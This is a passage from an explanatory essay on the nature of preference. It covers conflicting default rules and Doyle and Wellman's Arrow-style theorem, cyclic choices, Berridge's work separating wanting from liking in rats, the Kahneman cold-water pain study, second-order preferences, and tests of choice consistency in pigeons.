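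The reply answers the objection, but it makes it harder to say what preference adds to a plain description of the mechanism. Preference can add a prediction about what happens when the highest-ranked option is unavailable. Two programs might both conclude that Tweety flies when told that he is a bird. One contains only the instruction to draw that conclusion about birds, and the other uses the ranking of four situations. If we add that Tweety is a penguin, the ranking lets us predict that the second program will conclude that he doesn't fly. The instruction alone gives us no way to predict a second-best conclusion. Doyle's single rule is an intermediate case, since it ranks {a, c} above the two sets that contain both a and b but doesn't rank those two against each other.

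Even a full ranking of this kind would not be a preference on Hausman's account, which requires an evaluation that influences choice. It is closer to Guala's dispositions, in which some mechanism connects circumstances to behaviour, except that this ranking leads to a belief. It still has an effect, unlike the rankings of a mind that cannot choose and only contemplates the world.

A constitutive preference can also conflict with what the agent wants. Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was a child, and she now concludes that any dog is dangerous unless she knows it is harmless. Her mind is organised to favour this conclusion, so on the reply above she has a constitutive preference for it. But she pays a therapist to help her stop drawing it. We need the ranking built into her mind to predict what she will believe about a strange dog, and the opposite ranking to predict how she will spend her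 money.

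## What happens when a mind's own preferences conflict?

Doyle imagines someone who reasons by two default rules: accountants are usually mild mannered, and members of the Hell's Angels motorcycle club are usually rough mannered. She concludes that Bill is mild because he is an accountant, and that Spike is rough because he is a Hell's Angel. Then she learns that "Spike" is Bill's nickname, so her two conclusions contradict each other.

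If we read each rule as a preference among sets of conclusions, her two rules now give opposite rankings. Let m be "Bill is mild" and r be "Bill is rough". Each rule requires her to hold at least one of these conclusions, which leaves the sets {m}, {r} and {m, r}.

- The accountant rule ranks {m} above {r} and {m, r}.
- The Hell's Angel rule ranks {r} above {m} and {m, r}.

No consistent ranking contains both preferences, because {m} would have to be both above and below {r}. She breaks one of her own rules whatever she concludes.

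Doyle gives several reasons why it is hard for a designer to remove such conflicts in advance. Common-sense rules are suited to common situations and can conflict in rare ones, such as when an accountant is also a Hell's Angel. Guessing is meant to save effort, and checking every combination of rules beforehand would take as much effort as guessing saves. A program that combines the knowledge of several experts also contains their disagreements.

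General standards of good inference can also conflict. *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories* (Doyle and Wellman, 1991) gives the example of a baseball fan who wants to know how likely the New York Mets are to win today. She has records of their home games, of games in which Dwight Gooden pitched and of games in which Keith Hernandez played, and today's game has all three features. The record of past games with all three features is the most specific evidence, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable estimate, so the standards of specificity and reliability can favour different estimates.

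### A cycle inside one head

Guala's car buyer ended up with cyclic preferences because she compared cars two at a time and chose the one that was better on more criteria. Whenever three criteria rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, majority rule puts A above B, B above C, and C above A.

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May used cycles of intransitive preferences to argue that utility theory cannot even approximately describe people's preferences in many economic situations. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners.

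| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

All 17 students with cyclic preferences chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, as majority rule predicts. If each had been equally likely to cycle in either direction, the chance of all 17 cycling this way would have been 1 in 131,072. The other 45 students ranked the candidates transitively, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

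May took the shared direction as evidence that the 17 students were using majority rule, but careless answers could also explain it. If a student ranks the candidates by intelligence but slips once and picks C over A, her answers form the predicted cycle. Someone who ranks by looks or by wealth can also produce that cycle with one slip, but the opposite cycle would take two.

Researchers have to ask the same question more than once to separate slips from stable preferences. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, did this with choices where majority rule predicts cycles, and found that very few people repeated an intransitive pattern. Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, came closer to the original subject by asking people to choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. Their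 participants rarely showed cycles, and transitive models described most of them best. As *Risky decision making* (2016) points out, such results suggest that stable cycles of this kind are uncommon, but don't prove that people always satisfy transitivity.

The rule that produces the cycle is still hard to dismiss as irrational. In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi finds it natural to compare universities this way when research, teaching and outside influence matter about equally. Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider someone with twelve equally important criteria who prefers one option to another if it is better on at least eleven. If there are twelve options, and each criterion ranks them in the same circular order but starts from a different one, each option beats the next on eleven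 criteria, and the last beats the first.

### From voters to criteria

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority rule. He considered methods that take the complete and transitive rankings of a finite group of voters and return one complete and transitive ranking for the group. If there are at least three options and the voters may rank them in any way, no method satisfies all of these conditions:

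- Pareto principle: if every voter prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank x and y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the other voters prefer.

Doyle and Wellman replace the voters with criteria for preferring one inference to another. A criterion may be a single default rule or a general standard such as specificity. It ranks possible situations or states of belief, though it may not rank every pair. They seek a general method of combining such criteria and propose five conditions it should meet.

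| Condition | What it requires of the reasoner |
|---|---|
| Collective rationality | She can combine any rankings, with or without gaps, and the result is transitive. |
| Pareto principle | If some criterion ranks x above y and none ranks y above x, she ranks x above y. |
| Independence | Her ranking of x and y depends only on how the criteria rank those two. |
| Nondictatorship | No single criterion always prevails over all the others. |
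| Conflict resolution | If any criterion compares x and y, she compares them too, though she may rank them equal. |

They prove that no method satisfies all five conditions. They also show that the problem is one of degree. If a reasoner satisfies the first three conditions, then for any set of three or more possibilities on which she resolves every conflict, one criterion is a dictator. (Their printed definition makes a dictator's ties binding as well as its strict preferences. The theorem needs Arrow's looser definition, in which only strict preferences are binding, because otherwise she could avoid having a dictator by letting another criterion break the ties.) A similar result holds for belief revision when several partial preferences determine which beliefs to give up.

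Doyle and Wellman read the default rule "assume P unless you believe that P is false" as a ranking of belief states, with believing P best, believing that P is false second, and having no opinion worst. Unlike Doyle's earlier reading, this one allows any two belief states to be compared. They construct three belief states and six such rules that each rank them in a different order, covering all six possible orders, so Arrow's theorem applies to default rules too.

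Three rules are enough to reproduce the cycle. Suppose a traveller assumes that the train is running unless she believes it isn't, and has the same rule for the bus and the ferry. Suppose her other information allows her only three states of belief.

| State | Train | Bus | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Running | No opinion | Not running |
| B | Not running | Running | No opinion |
| C | No opinion | Not running | Running |

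From best to worst, the train rule ranks the three states A, B, C; the bus rule ranks them B, C, A; and the ferry rule ranks them C, A, B. By a majority of two rules to one, A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Why one criterion prevails

The proof of Arrow's theorem uses the same three rankings. A group of criteria is decisive if the reasoner ranks x above y whenever every criterion in the group does, whatever the other criteria favour. By the Pareto principle, all the criteria together are decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

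Divide a decisive group into two parts, G and H, and suppose that the criteria rank three options as follows:

- Criteria in G: A, B, C.
- Criteria in H: B, C, A.
- Criteria outside the group: C, A, B.

Both G and H rank B above C, so the reasoner must as well. If she ranks A above C, she sides with G against every other criterion. If she doesn't, she ranks C at least as high as A. Since she ranks B above C, she must also rank B above A by transitivity, which sides with H against every other criterion. So her ranking of one pair of options follows either G or H alone.

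We can extend this to other pairs. Suppose G prevailed on A over C. Take any other option D, and let the criteria in G rank A above C and C above D, while all other criteria rank C above both A and D. The reasoner ranks A above C, by independence, and C above D, because every criterion does. She therefore ranks A above D, by transitivity. We haven't specified how the criteria outside G compare A and D, so G always prevails on A over D, by independence. Similar steps cover every other pair, so G is decisive, and we can divide it again. If the number of criteria is finite, we eventually reach a decisive group containing a single criterion, which is a dictator.

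Doyle and Wellman observe that Arrow's argument holds even if individual criteria are incomplete. It requires only that the reasoner can compare two options whenever at least one criterion compares them, and Doyle and Wellman's condition of conflict resolution guarantees this.

### Ways out and their prices

One response is to accept a dictator and put the criteria in a fixed order of priority. The top criterion decides wherever it has a strict preference, and each lower one breaks ties left by those above it, as in alphabetical order. If the Hell's Angel rule comes first, the conclusion is that Bill is rough. Doyle and Wellman compare this to a hierarchy of courts and note that several systems of default reasoning work in a similar way. They object that it is too rigid, because a criterion can never override one above it, even if every other criterion agrees with it. If the baseball fan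 always puts specificity before reliability, she will trust a specific record of three games over a more general record of three hundred.

A designer can fix a bad result by adding a criterion that outranks the existing ones. In a well-known puzzle, someone with a loaded gun waits briefly, then fires at a man called Fred. Loaded guns normally stay loaded and living people normally stay alive, so a program might conclude either that Fred dies or that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and he lives. Some researchers added the principle that abnormal events happen as late as possible, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. But someone diagnosing a fault may have reason to look for the earliest abnormal event. The new criterion can also conflict with old ones, and because it always overrides them, people may not notice the conflict.

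Later work on default logic made priorities more flexible by allowing preferences among preferences. In law, a newer rule usually prevails over an older one, and a rule from a higher authority over one from a lower authority. If these two principles conflict, authority comes before recency. The reasoner can then work out the priorities for each case, but someone still has to supply the principle that settles the final conflict. These principles would not help with Bill, since neither rule about him is newer or has more authority.

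Amartya Sen showed that letting each criterion alone determine the ranking in its own area can conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose a program uses a medical and a legal criterion to rank four plans. The medical criterion ranks them Z, W, X, Y and alone determines the order of W and X. The legal criterion ranks them X, Y, Z, W and alone determines the order of Y and Z. The program must then rank W above X and Y above Z. Both criteria rank X above Y and Z above W, so by the Pareto principle the program must do the same, and the four preferences form a cycle.

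A more cautious reasoner accepts only undisputed conclusions, so she would conclude neither that Bill is mild nor that he is rough. If each criterion gives a complete ranking, she can rank x at least as high as y only when every criterion does. This rule satisfies all the conditions except conflict resolution. Her ranking is incomplete, like Ruth's, and may leave her unable to act. Doyle and Wellman describe a hungry donkey that prefers nearby food to distant food, and apples to hay. When the hay is nearby and the apples are distant, the donkey will starve if it waits for its preferences to agree.

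How cautious to be depends on what is at stake. Doyle imagines a doctor who knows that a patient has one of several diseases, and that the treatment for each would harm him if he has a different one. If the patient will probably recover anyway and the side effects are severe, the doctor should wait. If he will probably die untreated, she should guess which disease he has and treat it. Default rules about the diseases don't include the chance of recovery or the severity of the side effects. A reasoner also can't be cautious about everything, because if one criterion favours having an opinion about P and another favours having none, she must still do one or the other.

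Another approach is to limit which conflicts can arise. Suppose several sources estimate the length of a road, and each ranks the possible answers by how close they are to its own estimate. Of any three answers, the middle one is never ranked last. In the ABC, BCA, CAB pattern, each option comes last once, so the pattern can't occur. With an odd number of such sources, majority rule always gives a transitive ranking. But a designer who relies on this is limited in which rules she can add later, and Doyle and Wellman doubt that conclusions in general can be ordered along a single line, as lengths can. They prove that even a very simple form of default rule allows patterns like ABC, BCA, CAB.

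Criteria can also have comparable strengths. Suppose a student scores the three marriage candidates out of 10.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 1 | 17 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 |

Each column gives the same order as before, but the totals rank C first, then A, then B, with no cycle. But adding the columns is hard to justify. If we double the scores for intelligence, their order and relative differences stay the same, but A wins with 29 to C's 26. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method doesn't help, because it lets us choose any unit for each scale. Doyle and Wellman point out that measuring intensity within each criterion is not enough to escape the theorem, and that comparing levels across criteria gives only methods that are almost dictatorial. The reasoner needs both kinds of comparison. Doyle and Wellman suspect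 that designers will not want to assign a number to every possible situation.

Researchers on belief merging, the study of how to combine several sources' beliefs into one consistent set, often get such numbers by counting. They measure how far a possible situation is from a source's beliefs by the number of facts on which they differ, and choose the situation with the smallest total distance. Suppose Ann thinks Bill is mild and punctual, Bob thinks he is rough and punctual, and Carl thinks he is rough and unpunctual. The totals are:

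- Mild and punctual: 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
- Rough and punctual: 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.
- Rough and unpunctual: 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.
- Mild and unpunctual: 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

By this method, then, Bill is rough and punctual. But counting gives every fact equal weight, and the result can depend on how we divide the facts. Suppose we learn that no rough person in Bill's office is punctual. That leaves a tie between "mild and punctual" and "rough and unpunctual". If we now count punctuality in the morning and in the afternoon as two facts, "mild and punctual" wins because its total distance is smaller, 4 against 5.

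Finally, a reasoner could keep majority rule and accept occasional cycles. Her conclusion may then depend on the order in which she considers the options. As Bar-Hillel and Margalit explain, someone who wants B to win the ABC, BCA, CAB contest need only have A and C compared first, because C beats A and B then beats C.

### Does a mind have to meet these conditions?

Arrow's conditions are partly about fairness to voters, but criteria are not owed fairness. Doyle notes that many programs restore consistency by deleting some of their beliefs, which in a group of people would correspond to killing, exiling or brainwashing dissenters. Doyle and Wellman reject letting one criterion act as dictator because every known criterion is sometimes wrong, not because it would be unfair to the others. They would not object in principle to a single criterion that was always right.

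Doyle and Wellman's demand that a method for combining criteria should work for every possible set makes sense for a designer who expects to add new ones, but a particular mind has to combine only the criteria it has. They concede this when they discuss Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which treats a mind as a collection of many small, largely independent agents. Such a mind might function well enough even if it could not incorporate some preferences.

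Independence is the most controversial condition. To see what happens without it, suppose that three criteria rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. An option gets two points for each first place and one for each second. B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. If the reasoner rules out C and counts again, giving one point for each first place, A beats B by 3 to 2. Doyle and Wellman argue that excluding only inferior possibilities should not change what someone concludes.

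She can still avoid this reversal without satisfying independence. She can count the points once, over every possibility she can conceive of, and keep that ranking when she later rules out C, so B stays above A. But her ranking then depends on her original list of possibilities, so if she learns a new concept and has to extend the list, her preference between two old possibilities may change.

Doyle and Wellman also defend independence by arguing that, without it, an individual can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its preferences. This matters if the criteria come from experts who want their own opinions to prevail, but not if they are default rules.

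The remaining demand is to resolve every conflict. A mind may be unable to do this because it lacks information rather than a method. Doyle and Wellman conclude that even simple conflicts require evidence about which resolution is best. The rules about accountants and Hell's Angels don't indicate how people who are both tend to behave, so no method of combining the two rankings could reveal it. The reasoner could learn how Bill behaves by meeting him. If she has to decide whether to invite him to dinner before they meet, she should consider how bad it would be to be wrong.

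## Are wanting, liking and choosing the same thing?

When someone takes a second slice of cake, an economist can say that she prefers eating it to stopping. She may have taken it because the sight of it tempted her, because she enjoyed the first slice, or because she remembers enjoying cake at other times. She may also wish she cared less about cake. Psychologists can measure some of these states separately, and they have found that animals and people don't always pursue what gives them pleasure.

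*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes wanting from liking. Wanting, also called incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or of something that signals a reward. Liking is the pleasure of the reward once it arrives. Berridge puts both words in quotation marks because he means processes that can occur without conscious feeling. Wanting in this sense also differs from a considered desire, since an addict may feel a strong pull towards a drug she has decided to give up.

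### Rats that liked sugar but wouldn't eat

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, point out that the usual measures of reward can't separate wanting from liking. Psychologists record which food a rat chooses, how much it eats, or how hard it works for more. If a drug makes the rat stop working for sugar, the rat may like sugar less, or it may like sugar as much as before but want it less.

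The researchers therefore looked at rats' faces. Sugar makes a rat stick out its tongue and lick its paws, while bitter quinine makes it gape and shake its head. Human babies react to sweet and bitter tastes in similar ways on the day they are born. Researchers can put a solution directly into a rat's mouth through a thin tube, so the rat doesn't have to approach the food or decide to eat it.

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. Animals given drugs that block dopamine gradually stop working for food, as though they no longer enjoy it. To test this explanation, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, and 10 others with a harmless solution. They tube-fed the rats that stopped eating, and reported results only for the 12 that did not resume eating during the tests.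 These rats had lost on average 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, two brain areas involved in reward. Three had lost over 99% in both.

The 12 rats would have starved with food in front of them, but they showed as many signs of pleasure at sugar as the healthy rats did. They also showed more pleasure at a stronger sugar solution and the usual disgust at quinine.

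These reactions might have been just reflexes. Rats with a disconnected forebrain still react to sweet and bitter tastes, but they can't learn to find a taste disgusting. Berridge and Robinson therefore gave eight of the rats without dopamine and seven healthy rats a new sweet solution, followed by an injection that made them ill. After three pairings, both groups showed much less pleasure at the solution and much more disgust. One of the three most depleted rats still showed as much pleasure as before, but even that rat showed more disgust. In a third experiment, the sedative diazepam increased signs of pleasure in the rats without dopamine, as it does in healthy rats.

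The study used too few rats to rule out a small effect of dopamine on pleasure. But a small loss of pleasure would hardly explain why the rats ate nothing.

Wanting can also increase when liking doesn't. When researchers stimulate a rat's lateral hypothalamus with an electrode, it eats eagerly but shows no extra pleasure at sweet tastes, and if anything shows more disgust. Someone who judged only by how much the rats ate would wrongly conclude that the stimulated rats enjoyed their food more than usual and that the rats without dopamine didn't enjoy theirs.

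Berridge reports similar results in people. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people say they want more of a food or drug, but not how pleasant they say it is. Some newer medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and at least 15% of the patients who take them develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, apparently without enjoying these activities more. Drug addicts may also want a drug more without enjoying it more. According to the incentive-sensitization theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive, so signs of the drug trigger stronger wanting even if the drug gives less pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* adds that if dopamine produced pleasure, a sensitized addict should need less of the drug for the same enjoyment, which nobody thinks is how addiction works.

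### The salt lever

Wanting can also go against everything an animal has learned about a reward. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that came out of the walls of a chamber. After one lever appeared, the rat received a squirt of solution three times as salty as seawater in its mouth. After another it received sugar, and after the third it received nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

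After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that create a craving for salt by mimicking sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without salt or sugar. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached it, then sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

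When the researchers gave them the salt again later that day, the rats showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any previous day, and less than half as much disgust. Some days later, when their sodium levels had returned to normal, the lever became partly repulsive to them again, although they had not tasted such strong salt in the meantime.

When the rats first approached the lever, they had never experienced the strong salt as anything but disgusting, so they weren't acting on a memory of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). If we leave out a term for later events, the current pull of a cue is

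r + log κ,

where r is the value the animal has learned to associate with the cue, and κ represents the present state of its brain. Suppose r is −2. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull is −2 and the rat retreats. If κ rises to 150, its natural logarithm is about 5 and the pull is about 3, so the rat approaches. Multiplying r by κ would not work, because the result would be −300.

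The experiment separates wanting from the memory of past pleasure, but it doesn't separate wanting from liking as clearly as the one on dopamine. Over 80% of the rats also showed signs of pleasure at the lever itself, so wanting and liking seem to have changed together. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which rats that newly lacked sodium didn't do more of what had previously earned them salt until they had tasted it again. Such a rat's approach to the lever suggests that it prefers salt, but its failure to work for salt suggests that it doesn't.

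An economist can keep a single ranking, as with the coffee drinker who has tea before meetings, by treating salt when the rat lacks sodium as a different option from salt when it doesn't. But the economist couldn't have worked out from the rat's earlier behaviour where the new option would rank.

### Do faces show pleasure?

The evidence from rats relies heavily on facial reactions, and another measure gives a different result. Rats drink in bursts of licks, and the bursts are shorter when the sugar is weaker, so some psychologists use burst length as a measure of pleasure. According to *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024), drugs that block one family of dopamine receptors also shorten the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant.

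An earlier review, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015), objects that a rat has to approach a spout and choose to drink from it, so its licking depends on wanting as well as liking. Putting the solution directly into the rat's mouth avoids this problem. The objection is reasonable, but if researchers used it against every measure that responds to dopamine, no result could show that dopamine affects pleasure. It is also less convincing for burst length than for total intake, since a rat in the middle of a burst has already decided to drink.

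The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has a more theoretical objection. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his view that genes or learning specify certain rewards as goals. On this view, a single specification makes an animal both work for the reward and feel an emotion when it arrives, which is more efficient than evolving the two separately. This could explain why wanting and liking usually go together. But a single specification could set up two mechanisms, and an injury or a drug could then disrupt only one of them.

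It is also debatable whether a rat's face reveals a feeling. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that emotions are always conscious and that verbal reports are the best evidence for them. Berridge replies that we can't be certain of other people's feelings either, and that people's reports about their emotions are often wrong. The studies of people help because they found a similar separation in people's reports of their own pleasure.

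### Choosing the longer pain

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports a different gap between pleasure and choice. In the short trial, participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but distinctly less so for most of them. When participants later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority picked the long one.

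The long trial contained all the pain of the short one, plus another 30 seconds of it. The researchers relate the result to other evidence that people looking back on a bad experience give little weight to its duration and judge it mainly by its worst and final moments. For example, if a participant's pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 4 in the long trial, both trials have the same worst moment, but the long one ends with less pain.

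| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (level × seconds) | 480 | 660 |
| Average of the worst and final moments | 8 | 6 |

She has more pain in the long trial but remembers it as less bad.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) uses two senses of "utility" to describe such cases. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a decision, which economists infer from choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is, which is closer to what Bentham meant. People can report experienced utility at each moment or after the whole episode, and the two kinds of report may differ. In the cold-water experiment, the long trial had higher decision utility for most participants, although its experienced utility was lower.

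People also make mistakes when they predict how they will feel. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) report that we underestimate how well we will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever we are thinking about. They therefore explore whether economists should evaluate policies by measuring people's experiences instead of their preferences.

But the participants who chose the long trial may not have been mistaken. People often like things to improve, and a participant might care how an experience ends as well as how much it hurts. She could then choose the long trial knowing that it contains more pain. We can't tell from her choice alone whether she misjudged the pain or had aims besides avoiding it.

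Adding up moments of pain is also harder than the table suggests. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) discusses two conditions for dividing a life into episodes and adding up their utilities. The measurement must capture everything relevant about each moment, and each episode must be independent of the others. Episodes that meet both conditions may be hard to find. For instance, if the participant remembers the short trial as worse, she may dread her next visit to the laboratory more. A total that stops when she takes her hand out of the water would leave out the unpleasantness of that dread.

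The distinction matters most when one person has to choose for another. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, considers doctors who could prolong a painful procedure unnecessarily so that it ends with milder pain. Their patients would suffer more but judge the whole episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. A doctor who knew only that patients would choose the longer procedure might not realise that it hurt them more.

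### Preferring to prefer something else

People can also have preferences about their own preferences. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire to have a certain desire a second-order desire. One of his examples is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, so he doesn't want to act on the craving.

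Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants to take the drug, also wants not to, and hopes that the second desire will prevail. Another addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has the same two desires but doesn't care which prevails. If both take the drug, they behave the same way. But Frankfurt held that only the unwilling addict is a person, because a person must care which of their desires moves them to act.

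In *Preference among Preferences* (1974), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated such cases as comparisons. Take a smoker who prefers smoking but would prefer not to. If S is smoking and N is not smoking, she has two preferences:

- S ≻ N
- (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

The first line compares smoking with not smoking. The second compares preferring not to smoke with preferring to smoke. She would contradict herself if she preferred both S to N and N to S, but the second line implies only that she would like to prefer N to S, just as someone can wish she were tall without being tall.

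A single utility function can even represent both preferences if it covers her state of mind as well as what she does.

| Her preference | What she does | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Not smoking | Doesn't smoke | 10 |
| Smoking | Smokes | 6 |
| Smoking | Doesn't smoke | 3 |
| Not smoking | Smokes | 0 |

She currently prefers smoking, so she gets a utility of 6 if she smokes and 3 if she doesn't, and she smokes. If she could change her preference, she would stop smoking and have a utility of 10. Her ranking of the four situations satisfies both axioms, completeness and transitivity. But someone who saw her smoke would learn only that she ranks the second situation above the third. To learn that she ranks the first above the second, we might offer her a treatment that removes the craving and see whether she accepts it.

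The economist Amartya Sen proposed ranking preference rankings themselves. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he criticized economists for using a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what she should do, and her actual choices. He thought people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even though it makes them worse off. One ranking might therefore represent a person's welfare, another her welfare if she felt no sympathy for others, and a third her choices. She could then order these rankings from morally best to worst, and might judge her choices to be less generous than they should be but better than pure self-interest.

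Sen's proposal allows for moral judgements that a single ranking leaves out, but a complete ranking of rankings would be enormous. Without ties, three options can be ranked in six ways and ten options in 3,628,800. Nobody compares all of these, so such rankings of rankings are likely to be very incomplete.

### Desires or comparisons?

Frankfurt wrote about desires and Jeffrey about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a desire evaluates only one thing. In *Preferences vs. Desires*, Schulz (2015) asks whether the states that motivate us are fundamentally like desires or like preferences. He argues that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor the efficiency of the computations involved can settle the question. He favours preferences because they more easily explain some observed patterns in people's decisions.

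Cyclic choices illustrate how such an argument could work. If people desire each option with a certain strength and choose the one they desire more, their choices can't form a cycle unless those strengths change. If the basic states are instead separate comparisons between pairs of options, a cycle needs no special explanation. But experiments that repeat the same questions have found few stable cycles, so cyclic choices give Schulz's answer only limited support.

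Berridge's wanting looks more like a desire than a preference. A rat can want one lever when no other is present, and the formula r + log κ assigns a value to that lever alone. When two levers appear together, the rat may simply approach the one it wants more strongly, so that its preference results from two separate states. People may also have comparative states that don't result from separate desires, for instance when they weigh up two jobs.

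### What it costs to separate them

If we distinguish wanting, liking and considered approval, a person has several rankings instead of one, and we need more than their choices to discover them. Nandi (2018) illustrates this in *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, a proposal for teaching an artificial intelligence what people value. In the example, Bob is on a diet and has a sweet tooth, and Nandi scores three situations by how much Bob likes, wants and approves of them.

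| Situation | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees sugar and eats it | 5 | 20 | −10 |
| Sees sugar and doesn't eat it | 0 | −20 | 5 |
| Doesn't see sugar or eat it | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If Bob eats the sugar, either liking or wanting could have produced the choice. If he resists, he probably acted on what he approves of, but his choice doesn't show how much he liked or wanted the sugar. Nandi therefore suggests inferring liking from facial expressions, wanting from behaviour, and approval from what people say. Nandi also shows that the best situation for Bob depends on how we combine the scores for liking, wanting and approval. Wanting alone favours eating the sugar, while a rule that guards against very low scores favours not seeing it. Economists who use several rankings therefore face the same problem as a reasoner whose default rules conflict.

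Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem makes decision utility nearly unique, but there is no such theorem for counts of a rat's facial reactions. Berridge and Robinson counted every two seconds of rhythmic tongue movements, or every five seconds of paw-licking, as one reaction, so that the more frequent actions wouldn't dominate the score. This convention is sensible and good enough to show that two groups of rats react similarly, but it doesn't let us say that a rat likes one solution twice as much as another, or subtract its liking from its wanting.

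Daniel Hausman thinks we can recognise all these states without needing more than one concept of preference. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), he agreed with Sen that people's motives are complex and that preferences are more than choices. But he argued that economists should keep one concept, a ranking that reflects everything relevant to the choice, and study separately the many factors that produce it. On this view, the smoker prefers to smoke. Her craving and the pleasure of smoking are among the causes of that preference, and her wish to be rid of it is a separate preference about something else. The rats without dopamine did not prefer eating to not eating, because the pleasure of food no longer influenced their behaviour as it normally would.

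Hausman's approach keeps the formal theory intact, and researchers can still study wanting and liking. But it is hard to reconcile with his idea that a preference is an evaluation. Berridge cites a study in which cocaine addicts worked for doses too small to feel, and chose them over salt water. If their preference includes everything that influences their choice, they preferred the cocaine. But they may have had no opinion about which infusion was better, and could not have felt a difference in pleasure. So either some preferences aren't evaluations, or an unconscious pull towards one of two things counts as evaluating it more highly.

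## Do animals and simpler organisms have economic preferences?

The axioms of preference concern only how an agent ranks its options, so we can test them on an animal without knowing what it enjoys or thinks. Economists and biologists have tested them on rats, pigeons, bees and jays, and even on an organism that has no brain. Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, but it is not obvious that this makes their choices consistent.

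### Pigeons on half pay

In the 1970s the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio worked with psychologists to study how laboratory animals respond to income and prices. A rat might have two levers that deliver different liquids. Its income is the number of presses the researchers allow it, and the price of a liquid is the number of presses it takes to get a millilitre. In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (1975), Kagel, Battalio and colleagues found that animals bought more of a good when its price fell and less when its price rose. However, large changes in the prices of essential goods severely disrupted the animals' behaviour.

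When a price rises, an animal may buy less only because its purchasing power has fallen. Economists separate this from the effect of the price itself by raising the animal's income until it can just buy what it bought before. *Demand Curves for Animal Consumers* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1981) reports that animals bought less of the good whose price had risen even with this compensation.

In *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, Kagel and Battalio (1980) used the same idea to test the weak axiom on four pigeons that worked for food. Suppose a pigeon gets one helping for every 50 pecks and pecks 5,000 times a session. The researchers then give it half its usual food free and require 100 pecks for each additional helping.

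| Pecks | Helpings on full pay | Helpings on half pay, with 50 free |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 80 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 7,000 | 140 | 120 |

The pigeon can still have its old combination of work and food. If it now pecks 7,000 times for 120 helpings, it violates the weak axiom, because at the original rate it could have had even more food for that much work but chose to peck 5,000 times. If it pecks 3,000 times for 80 helpings, it doesn't violate the axiom, because at the original rate 3,000 pecks would have earned fewer than 80 helpings. A consistent pigeon may therefore work less after the change, but not more. All four pigeons' choices satisfied the axiom.

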